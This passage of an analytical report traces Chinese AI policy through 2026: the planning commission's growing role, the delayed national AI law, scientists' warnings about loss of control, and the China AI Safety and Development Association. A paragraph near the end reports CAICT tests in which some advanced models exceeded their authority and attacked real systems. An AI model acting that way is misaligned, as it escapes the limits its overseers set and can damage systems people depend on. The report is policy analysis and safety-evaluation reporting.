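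Outsiders succeeded in both strict and lenient periods, but they were different people with different requests. In 2020 and 2021, sociologists and a magazine called for the state to restrain delivery platforms, and officials who were already disciplining those platforms listened. In 2023, officials listened to scholars and companies that wanted less regulation. An economic downturn may therefore just help people whose advice costs industry little, without making policymaking more open.

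The 2026 rules on AI companions don't fit this pattern well. Companies and legal scholars who complained about the draft's scope got a narrower definition, but in the same revision officials also banned virtual partners for minors. Both sides gained something at a time when the economy and the state of the technology favored different approaches to regulation.

### The planning commission's rise

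The clearest institutional change in 2023 was that the NDRC, the economic planning agency, joined the signatories of the generative AI measures, listed second after the CAC. Singer and Sheehan treat this position as a sign of rank, because the order of signatures on a major regulation partly reflects each agency's influence.

The NDRC's place as second signatory of the measures is weaker evidence of its contribution than the Carnegie account suggests. The State Council's standard list of ministries puts the NDRC ahead of education, science, industry and public security, and the signatories after the CAC follow that list. Once the NDRC had agreed to sign, it would have come second however much it had contributed. According to Sheehan's table of policy documents, the same four ministries appear in the same order on the 2021 guidance on algorithms.

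The fact that the NDRC signed the third regulation at all is better evidence of its influence. It hadn't signed the first two, or the 2021 guidance that the CAC issued with eight other bodies. Sheehan's 2023 paper didn't include the NDRC among the five agencies it named as most significant in AI regulation. The paper came out on July 10, the date on the order the NDRC signed. Sheehan had suggested that the science ministry might gain influence as regulators turned to the training of models, but the NDRC gained more.

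The NDRC has also promoted reviews that check whether a new rule fits the government's economic policy, including the rule's likely effect on business confidence. These reviews could give it a say even over rules it doesn't sign. Singer and Sheehan conclude that the NDRC challenged the CAC's dominance, although the CAC kept control of content.

DeepSeek's success did not reverse the NDRC's gain in influence. In 2026 the NDRC cosigned the rules on AI companions and the policy document on AI agents. It also leads the campaign to spread AI through the economy and now speaks publicly for the national AI law. An agency that gains a role during a crisis has good reason to keep it afterward, so influence is unlikely to shift back and forth between agencies as neatly as the word "cycle" implies.

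### The law that has not arrived

In 2023, Sheehan suggested that a draft of the national AI law could appear by the end of 2024, and he expected officials to spend another six to eighteen months revising it. On that schedule, the revisions would have ended by mid-2026 at the latest. On November 4, 2026, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* reported that China still had no unified national law on AI.

The legislature has not scheduled an AI law either. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, lists 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. AI is on neither list. The "healthy development of AI" appears only among the preparatory projects, which the responsible bodies are supposed to research and draft and the committee will review if circumstances warrant. The plan names many other laws in that category by title, but it lists AI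 only as a subject for legislation, next to online violence and the tax system.

China's legislature can act quickly when it has a draft law. It first reviewed a law on cross-border corruption on August 25, 2026, and passed it on November 6. At the same session it ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but did not pass an AI law.

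Officials have repeatedly promised faster progress on AI legislation, as the justice minister did in March 2026. In May, MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the cabinet planned to accelerate a comprehensive AI law. NDRC officials made similar promises in July and November. The legislature has been more cautious, promising only further research in its March work report, according to China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). Xu Anbiao, a member of the NPC Standing Committee, told Global Times that AI legislation was a global problem and had to balance regulation against protection.

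Singer and Sheehan connect the delay in passing a comprehensive AI law to the effort to help Chinese companies catch up. That may explain the delay in 2023 and 2024, but the law did not follow when leaders regained their confidence in 2025. Many officials and scholars also seem to prefer narrow rules for now. The legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), favored specific regulations first and a comprehensive law once conditions allow. They wanted legislators to focus on removing barriers to AI development. *Outlook* magazine (2026) described local AI laws as a way to explore approaches for later national rules.

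The Cybersecurity Law was a reasonable precedent for Sheehan's forecast, but it followed more than a decade of narrower internet rules, and he expected AI regulation to develop the same way much faster. The longer estimate he gave Colville in 2024 has proved more accurate.

He expected a capstone for the existing regulations, but the law that officials now describe may also differ from that. According to Caixin, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said in November 2026 that China would speed up a basic, comprehensive law and also improve legislation to secure the supply of data, computing power and algorithms. Some of this is industrial policy. If a national law passes, that alone won't show that Beijing has tightened control, because much of the text could be about helping companies.

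### Tightening and promotion together

Since July 2025, Beijing has given companies new duties while making it easier for them to operate. The companion rules are the strictest new measure for a particular product. In August 2026, the government submitted a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law to the legislature. According to the *People's Daily* (2026), self-driving cars would have to pass a test of their ability to follow traffic rules before using the roads, and their manufacturers or importers would be responsible for violations. The draft would also ban platforms from using algorithms to force, indulge or tacitly allow their workers to break traffic laws, a problem *Renwu* had described among delivery riders six years earlier. If enacted, the ban would be part of a national law, which ranks above any CAC regulation.

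Companies have been able to register more chatbots, and to do so faster. China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reported that the government will deepen its AI Plus campaign between 2026 and 2030 to create new sources of growth. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* cites an estimate that a national computing network will attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment over the same five years. The NDRC spokesman who gave this figure also promised to deal with AI's effects on jobs.

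Neither version of the cycle predicts this combination well. The new restrictions suggest that confident leaders tighten control even when growth is weak, while the easier filing and the investment suggest that weak growth restrains them. The problem may be measuring policy on a single scale from loose to strict. Most of the new duties apply to products that could hurt identifiable people, such as lonely teenagers, delivery riders and pedestrians. These duties cost the companies that train large models relatively little, so officials can protect the public from these harms without giving up much growth.

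The two conditions have also become harder to judge. In July 2026 an NDRC official said the economy had recovered steadily in the first half of the year, apart from a dip in April, but still faced difficulties. AI was booming, with a core industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 and over 6,200 companies, according to China Daily's *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026). Chinese leaders could reasonably feel that China was strong in AI, but in Sheehan's view American companies had regained some of their lead by mid-2026 because they had more money and computing power.

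### Did strict rules hold China back?

Americans who oppose AI regulation often argue that regulation would help China win. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary program for testing powerful models thirty days before release. He had canceled an earlier version with a ninety-day period, saying he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The day after the signing, Sheehan (2026) replied in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that China had largely caught up during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules.

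Sheehan does not claim that regulation caused this success, and he acknowledges that the 2023 measures slowed companies at first. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. But he thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than regulation. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies such as Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build large systems.

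He also credits China's regulatory approach, which officials call "small, fast, flexible." They issue narrow rules quickly, revise them later and leave many details to technical standards. Regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms in 2022, but they have since spent years meeting companies and reviewing their tests, and Sheehan says this has made enforcement more reasonable.

The argument is strong against the claim that a country with strict AI rules cannot compete. It is much weaker as evidence that the rules did little to slow China down, because nobody knows how quickly China would have caught up without them. The companies that abandoned generative AI might have built good models. The final measures also exempted research, and their tests deal mainly with what a chatbot may tell the public, so they interfered less with improving a model's ability to code or solve math problems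 than one might expect from their length.

In their 2025 paper, Singer and Sheehan wrote that Beijing had loosened its rules so that companies could catch up, while Sheehan's 2026 article emphasizes how strict the rules were. Both can be true, since the final measures were less strict than the draft and still stricter than any in the United States. But an opponent of regulation could cite the 2025 paper to argue that Chinese companies succeeded because officials loosened the rules. American policymakers can more safely conclude that rapid progress is compatible with moderate testing requirements than that it is compatible with any amount of regulation.

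Others had explained China's progress differently in the weeks before Sheehan's article. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) credited help from the Communist Party and "highly suspicious means." One such method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. In written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026, Kyle Chan agreed that distillation was a serious problem but said it could improve a model only so much. Chan pointed to original Chinese research and to the large share of Chinese researchers at leading AI conferences, using figures that Sheehan had helped compile.

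Chan's evidence supports Sheehan's view that talent matters more than regulation, but it doesn't settle how cautious Washington should be. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company, not an American one, had made the breakthrough of late 2022. Someone who fears that outcome may object even to a rule that delays American companies by only a few months, and China's experience with its 2023 measures suggests a delay that long is possible.

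## How scientists' warnings about catastrophic AI risk entered official policy

The scholars and companies who objected to the draft generative AI rules in 2023 wanted the government to require less of developers. In the same months, other Chinese experts, including some of the country's most eminent computer scientists, were warning that advanced AI could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. The harm they feared had not happened, so they had no scandal like the one over delivery riders to point to and depended more on their standing with officials.

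Sheehan argued in August 2024 that senior academics in China often have a stronger voice in policy than academics in the United States, where technology executives tend to dominate the debate. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to argue about policy in public, while the government fills its advisory bodies with academics and consults them on new policies.

He does not measure the difference, and the claim is more convincing for public debate than for private access. Baidu lobbied over the 2023 draft, and technology companies helped write the standard for chatbots. Few professors have the kind of access that DeepSeek's chief executive had when he met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi soon after the company released R1 (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

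### How scientists reach officials

Ministries appoint academics to expert committees. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the science ministry's committee on AI governance and advises the State Council. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the same committee. Only a few scientists have lectured to the Politburo. Gao Wen did so in 2018. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the April 2025 lecture, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety, helped host some of the events it reports on.

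State-backed laboratories give scientists money and a platform. The Shanghai AI Lab, under its director Zhou Bowen, publishes policy papers alongside its technical safety research. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence held a full day of talks on the risks of advanced AI, with prominent Chinese and Western computer scientists.

Scientists also meet foreign counterparts. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, the only Chinese winner of computer science's highest prize, the Turing Award, is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings begun in October 2023 at which Chinese and Western experts sign joint warnings. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a Tsinghua center that has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. Governments may have more use for such unofficial talks now. In May 2026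 China and the United States agreed to open an official dialogue on AI after a two-year freeze, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Sheehan has proposed that unofficial meetings handle the less sensitive subjects.

A famous foreign visitor can also help scientists reach senior officials. In July 2025, on what seems to have been his first visit to China, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Yao and two American technology executives joined him. The official account mentions safety but not which risks they discussed.

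Scientists do not hold these positions independently of the party. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) describes how government actors "actively cultivated and led" a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies behind China's approach to AI ethics. If so, when an official text resembles a scientist's warning, officials may have listened to the scientist, or they may have chosen a scientist who shared their concerns.

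### Gao Wen's 2021 paper

Gao Wen directs a major AI laboratory and was a dean at Peking University. In 2021 he and six coauthors published one of the first prominent Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. The paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2021), traces the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people could not control. It proposes assessing a system by its abilities, motives and behavior. Its remedies include strictly limiting a system's basic values during research and giving it human values once it is in use.

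The abstract says only that humans "might face significant security risks," but Sheehan reports that the paper goes on to describe a system that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The paper concludes that without sufficient countermeasures, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic." Sheehan thinks the argument was unoriginal but notable because of Gao's influence in political circles.

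The paper was funded by a consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body that advises on technology, which shows how close this research was to government. The project was about the *anquan* and "independent and controllable" (自主可控) development of AI. In Chinese technology policy, the second phrase usually means freedom from foreign suppliers. Gao's team wrote about machines escaping human control, while the project's title suggests an interest in national security and self-reliance. Officials who read the project's results could have taken up either concern.

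Gao's Politburo lecture is weaker evidence that the leaders heard this warning, because he gave it about three years before the paper came out. He also sounded less worried by July 2024. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month, he described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou called for an urgent shift of research toward safety. The paper does have a personal link to the later warnings, because one of Gao's coauthors, Huang Tiejun, was dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence when it held its 2023 safety forum.

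### The phrase "under human control"

On September 25, 2021, Xue's committee issued a set of ethical norms, translated as *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, that included the sentence "Ensure that AI is always under human control." Sheehan calls this the first hint that specific concerns about advanced AI were entering Chinese policy discussions, because human control is central to AI safety research.

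The sentences around the control clause suggest a more ordinary meaning, because they give people the right to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it at any time and shut it down. In its introduction, the committee lists the public concerns it considered, such as privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness, and does not mention catastrophe. The South China Morning Post also explained the clause alongside the user's right to opt out. A committee member who feared superintelligence could have added the clause, but so could someone thinking about consumers who can't switch off a recommendation feed.

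In its 2019 principles, the committee had already promised to "research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" (DigiChina's *Translation*). Some concern about future systems therefore came before Gao's paper, and Sheehan does not claim that the paper influenced the norms.

Two years later, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules, at the Belt and Road Forum on October 18, 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes a request that research and development bodies "ensure that AI always remains under human control." In Sheehan's view, this echoed the 2021 norms and gave the top leadership's endorsement to a principle that had come from one ministry's experts.

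The match is the best textual link between the scientists and the leadership, but Sheehan leaves out two diplomatic papers from the intervening years. In December 2021, less than three months after the norms, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) that AI weapon systems "must be under human control" and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. Xinhua (2022) reported that China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a broader paper on AI ethics to a meeting on conventional weapons in Geneva in November 2022. According to a database summary, that paper, the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022), stressed human control in research and development. Xi's initiative also uses the phrase in a sentence about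 research and development, whereas the 2021 norms put it next to users' rights.

| Date | Text | Who issued it | What people should control |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | Science ministry's expert committee | AI in general, alongside users' rights to refuse or stop it |
| December 2021 | Paper on military AI | Foreign Ministry | Weapon systems |
| November 2022 | Paper on AI ethics | Chinese government, through its disarmament ambassador | AI research and development |
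| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi, with the text from the Foreign Ministry | AI, as a duty of those who develop it |
| July 2026 | Speech at the World AI Conference | Xi | AI in general, alongside measures against "loss of control" |

The phrase could easily have reached Xi's initiative through diplomats who had learned it in negotiations over autonomous weapons. The ministry still applies it to weapons, including in an April 2025 submission on military AI. But the diplomats may originally have taken the phrase from Xue's committee or from scientists who advised them. A week after China submitted the ethics paper, committee member Zeng Yi presented it to foreign readers in a newspaper article, Zeng (2022), *China responsible on AI ethical governance*. The article shows that he was willing to promote the paper, but it isn't evidence that he helped write it.

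Zeng and Chinese diplomats appeared together again in July 2023, at a UN Security Council briefing on AI. Zeng warned of human extinction. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the world had to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes both statements. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to restrain advanced AI, so it chose encouraging examples. Zhang was speaking about AI in general, three months before Xi's initiative, so his remarks suggest more strongly than the weapons papers do that Chinese diplomats had begun to think about AI that no one could stop.

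Xi made the meaning of "human control" clearer in July 2026, when he attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). In his speech, which MIRI also quotes, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. In 2021, the phrase could have referred to a user's right to leave an app, but Xi's wording in 2026 can't mean only that.

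### Public warnings and the Bletchley summit

ChatGPT made catastrophic risk a much more common subject in China. In May 2023, Zeng and other Chinese experts signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In October, Yao and Xue coauthored a paper on extreme risks with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer. They called on major technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists also attended the first of the international dialogues that month.

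Sheehan tells this history before he describes the government's clearer statements, and links the two by noting that "many of the country's elite scientists" were by then warning of these risks. The dates only partly support this link. Xi announced his initiative in the same month that the joint paper came out and the first dialogue took place, and officials would have prepared a major speech to foreign leaders well in advance. If scientists influenced the initiative, it was more likely through the statements and meetings of that spring and summer, or in private.

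The initiative's other demands also suit China's interests in its rivalry with the United States. It opposes "forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures." The United States had imposed restrictions on chip exports a year earlier. The clause on human control required no concession from China and made it easier to present the whole package as responsible.

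In November 2023 China sent a delegation of academics to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, led by Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The delegation came from the same academic and ministerial circles as the 2021 norms, which is consistent with the explanation that scientists had brought the issue into government.

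But the fear of exclusion explains China's signature at least as well. Chinese officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would make rules for AI without them, and Britain's invitation to China was controversial. The declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories. Even a government unconcerned about runaway AI would have had good reason to attend. Sheehan accepts that the summit did not show whether Beijing was truly concerned or maneuvering.

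China's behavior in private talks with Washington also suggests diplomatic motives. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a participant in the Biden administration's efforts to raise AI safety with Beijing recalls that the first response was "essentially a cold shoulder." Chinese officials resented the export controls and disliked holding such talks during a competition. They changed their approach after realizing that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking carried little risk. This is one American's interpretation, but it includes no role for Chinese scientists.

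### From the Third Plenum to the Politburo

Domestic party documents are better evidence than summit declarations because the party does not write them mainly to impress foreigners. The Third Plenum's July 2024 decision called on officials to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence." The clause is in a section on public safety, near passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leaders were thinking of large-scale dangers rather than politically unwelcome chatbot answers, which the decision mentions elsewhere. Concordia AI reads the clause similarly in its 2024 review, *AI Safety in China*.

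This placement settles part of the usual ambiguity of *anquan*, but it doesn't show that the leaders had loss of control over AI in mind. The party's official explanation of the decision mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in the *People's Daily* did call for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. According to Singer and colleagues, its author was a senior official in Jiangsu Province, so the article may reflect a provincial reading of the decision more than what the drafters meant.

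Scientists had been especially vocal in the weeks before the plenum. At the World AI Conference in early July, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Xue led the drafting of *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a report released there that called on governments to fund safety tests and share them widely. Gao, Zhou, Zeng and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan spoke at a Concordia AI forum the next day.

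These speeches probably came too late to explain the clause, since the party would have spent much longer drafting the decision. The clause is also about supervising AI, whereas Xue's report called for paying for tests and sharing the results. Xi certainly thought highly of Yao that year and praised his scientific work in a public letter, but the letter does not show that Xi accepted Yao's warnings.

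The Politburo's study session of April 2025 has the most direct connection to a scientist, because Zheng Nanning lectured at it. The official account included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Three months later, Zheng told the World AI Conference that AI in charge of its own training could exceed "the boundaries of human forecasts and control," and that a rush to deploy AI would probably weaken human oversight.

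Zheng's lecture to the Politburo is not public, so it is unclear whether he told it the same thing. Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about such risks. He may have persuaded the leaders in April, or he may have raised the subject in July because they had by then made it safe and fashionable to discuss.

The wording of the April account is not evidence of any particular scientist's influence either. Zhang Jun had already asked the Security Council for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" in 2023, and the Third Plenum's decision used similar language about biosafety. Chinese officials also use the terms monitoring, warning and response for floods and epidemics. This suggests that the leaders had put AI in a familiar category of emergencies, but it doesn't show who persuaded them.

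Scientists are still the most likely source of the underlying idea. No accident in China had shown that people could lose control of an AI system, so officials must have learned of the possibility from Chinese or foreign experts. Gao, Yao, Xue and Zeng were well placed to tell them. The documents show that these scientists had access and that official language moved closer to their views over four years, but not that any particular scientist was responsible for a clause. The drafters' own testimony does establish that kind of link for the delivery riders.

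### The contest to become China's AI safety institute

The clearest achievement of the safety-minded scientists is an organization. At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to study and test advanced AI. Britain's had a budget of about £50 million a year and more than a hundred staff. Other governments followed, and in November 2024 ten members formed an international network of institutes. China wasn't a member, though some Chinese experts joined the first meetings in San Francisco.

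DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists possible reasons for China's absence. Chinese agencies may have been unable to agree on an institute, the organizers may have wanted only friendly countries, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. In any case, China had no official counterpart to send.

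Singer and colleagues reconstruct what happened next from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists responded enthusiastically when the physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. The Third Plenum's call for AI oversight the next month encouraged them, although it did not mention an institute. Rumors spread, and competing groups began presenting themselves as candidates.

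Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June, and later led a new Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works at the city level. A similarly named group started in Shanghai. Websites appeared that claimed to represent the national institute. In September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network," which he presented as roughly equivalent to an AI safety institute. No official announcement followed for months.

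The national body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as the name on Zeng's slide, so the plan, or at least its title, had existed for five months. Zeng became one of CnAISDA's listed experts, but his Beijing institute and the Shanghai group were not among the members. The winning coalition centered on Tsinghua, which provides CnAISDA's address and telephone number.

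The eight founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association are Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two bodies under the industry ministry: the think tank CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The center, which helps run industry associations and serves the military industry, had done little international work on AI, so its inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues. They suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent the interest in "development" among members more concerned with safety.

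Singer and colleagues treat Yao, Xue and Fu Ying as the main policy entrepreneurs, people who put years of effort and their own standing into getting the idea adopted. Fu is not listed on CnAISDA's website, but she announced its launch and explained it in the *South China Morning Post*. She disagreed with some Western views. Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models for anyone to download could be catastrophic, and Fu replied that open models are easier to misuse but make problems easier to find. This position also suits China, whose companies are among the leading developers of open models.

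### A network that does no testing itself

CnAISDA is a coalition rather than a new agency, and Canada, France and India had recently chosen similar structures. This let the party include several rival institutions without choosing one over the others, and postpone deciding who should supervise advanced AI. The drawback is that nobody in particular is responsible for results. When Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

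CnAISDA also tests no models. The British and American institutes examine whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Some of CnAISDA's members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab, do comparable work, but they were already doing it before CnAISDA existed. CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign institutes. This was a new step for Beijing, which has traditionally preferred to discuss such matters at the United Nations.

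CnAISDA addresses foreign readers differently from Chinese ones in its launch document, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. The Chinese version refers only to giving early warning of such systems (进行预警). It does not mention thresholds, which would require someone to decide when a model is too dangerous. The organization's name also puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

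Still, both versions mention existential risks, which was unusual by 2025. Neither France nor India discussed the possibility of losing control of advanced AI when they announced their own institutes that January. A government that wanted only to take part in international discussions could have chosen a less contentious subject. The choice therefore suggests that the founders' concern is genuine, though it is weaker evidence of what the officials who approved the project believe.

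Singer and colleagues also distinguish the founders' motives from the government's. They think the experts are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, while the government supports the group probably mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. Economic growth remained the government's first priority. They also suggest that the CnAISDA group may be influencing the leadership's thinking, and cite Xi's remarks at the April 2025 Politburo session. But that session came only about two months after the launch, and the warning language was already in official use. The remarks are better evidence of similar concerns than of one side persuading the other. The interviews might have revealed more, but people who helped found an organization have reason to emphasize its influence.

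Some American analysts doubt that the Chinese government even wants serious talks. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommended narrow talks and maximum pressure through export controls. Sheehan is less pessimistic, but he also advises against taking officials at their word. He thinks detailed discussion can reveal whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. So CnAISDA has some value even if Beijing created it for diplomatic reasons, because foreign experts can ask its members how they test for a particular danger and judge the answers.

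### CnAISDA since Paris

Singer and colleagues called the July 2025 World AI Conference an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China, and the results were mixed. CnAISDA organized a three-hour session on development and safety, the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

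Huo Fupeng, who directs a center at the economic planning agency, told the session that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the government." According to Concordia AI, no official had confirmed this publicly before. Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the planning agency might be CnAISDA's patron. Huo's appearance makes this more plausible, and such patronage would fit the agency's growing role in AI policy since 2023, but he didn't say which part of the government gave the support.

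The session also released a new version of voluntary safety commitments that a CAICT-led industry alliance had first published in December 2024. Signatories now promised to take part in international dialogue and to prevent risks in "frontier fields," without defining those risks. Concordia AI counted five companies in addition to the original 17. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek, one of the first signatories, was absent from the second round. The new website may have listed earlier signatories whether or not they endorsed the revised text.

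In the AI Frontiers article, based largely on their June paper, Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system." CnAISDA therefore did not fulfill the Third Plenum's request for supervision, and any binding duties for developers would have to come from regulators.

A year later, on July 18, 2026, the day after Xi's speech on loss of control, CnAISDA organized a closed-door discussion of AI safety and critical infrastructure at the same Shanghai conference. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (2026), in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"*, reported more than seventy participants, including visitors from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore. Yao listed the main dangers as misuse,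 loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion," and described his Tsinghua team's progress in automating tests of advanced models. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Lab presented a way to grade the maturity of an organization's safety practices.

The members again did the technical work. Tsinghua's institute wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research" on evaluating frontier AI. This suggests wider ambitions than in 2025, but the institute did not announce a laboratory, a budget or any authority over Chinese companies. One topic for that evening's open discussion was the role AI safety research institutions should have.

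## How much influence safety-minded scientists have over binding rules

A warning about AI can succeed at four levels: the public notices it, officials adopt its language, experts write it into technical guidance that companies may follow, or regulators turn it into a binding duty. The complaint about delivery algorithms led to a binding duty sixteen months after *Renwu* published its investigation. Chinese scientists have warned publicly of catastrophic AI risk since at least 2021. By December 2026, their concerns had entered technical guidance but had apparently not led to any enforceable duty.

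### Attention and official language

Public attention is the easiest level to document. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* printed a conversation between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng also led a report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the report's roughly 40 contributors warned of risks to international security "and even human survival" and noted that only a few countries take part in joint testing of advanced models. The party's newspaper and its internet regulator would hardly have given Zeng a platform if the subject were off limits, though neither text is government policy.

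Official language on AI risk became much stronger in 2026. In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of reactions to the article. The article did not call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. Later that month, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website repeated that AI must always remain under human control and called for safety "red lines." It did not mention the threat to survival or say where the lines should be, and it asked for room for companies to experiment.

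Such language can lead to regulation, as it did within two years of the Central Committee's 2020 request for rules on algorithms and deepfakes. The Third Plenum asked for AI oversight systems in July 2024, but almost two and a half years later there is still no regulation on catastrophic risk. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the CAC had a head start on algorithms and deepfakes and the plenum's request was vaguer. Still, the delay suggests that language in party documents has little effect until an agency wants to act on it.

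### Voluntary promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the CAICT-led industry alliance's AI safety commitments, which covered areas such as safety teams, testing, data security and transparency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, which reviewed the first months of 2025, also reported that frontier risks were entering plans for technical standards. Both the commitments and the standards plans count as technical guidance. Regulators cannot fine a signatory for ignoring the commitments, though it may be embarrassed if it does.

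CAICT itself seems dissatisfied with this arrangement. Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote in a Xinhua newspaper on October 28, 2026, that China should put industry commitments and risk-management standards into practice so that safety requirements do not remain on paper. Hu wanted companies to repeatedly test their models and fix the problems they find.

The article also contains some of the clearest evidence that Chinese institutions are studying loss of control as a practical problem. CAICT had tried to reproduce foreign reports of AI models breaking out of their assigned tasks. Hu reported that some advanced models exceeded their authority and attacked real systems under certain test conditions, but cautioned that such incidents do not prove AI is generally out of control or conscious. Still, prompting a model not to use the internet is no substitute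 for disconnecting it, and Hu recommended limits on permissions, independent audits, and human approval for operations involving money, important data or production equipment.

### What Framework 2.0 added

The most detailed Chinese guidance on catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. TC260, the standards committee, published it with China's computer emergency response center, under the CAC's guidance. Contributors came from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei and from leading universities. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the framework a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, but they stress that it is not binding.

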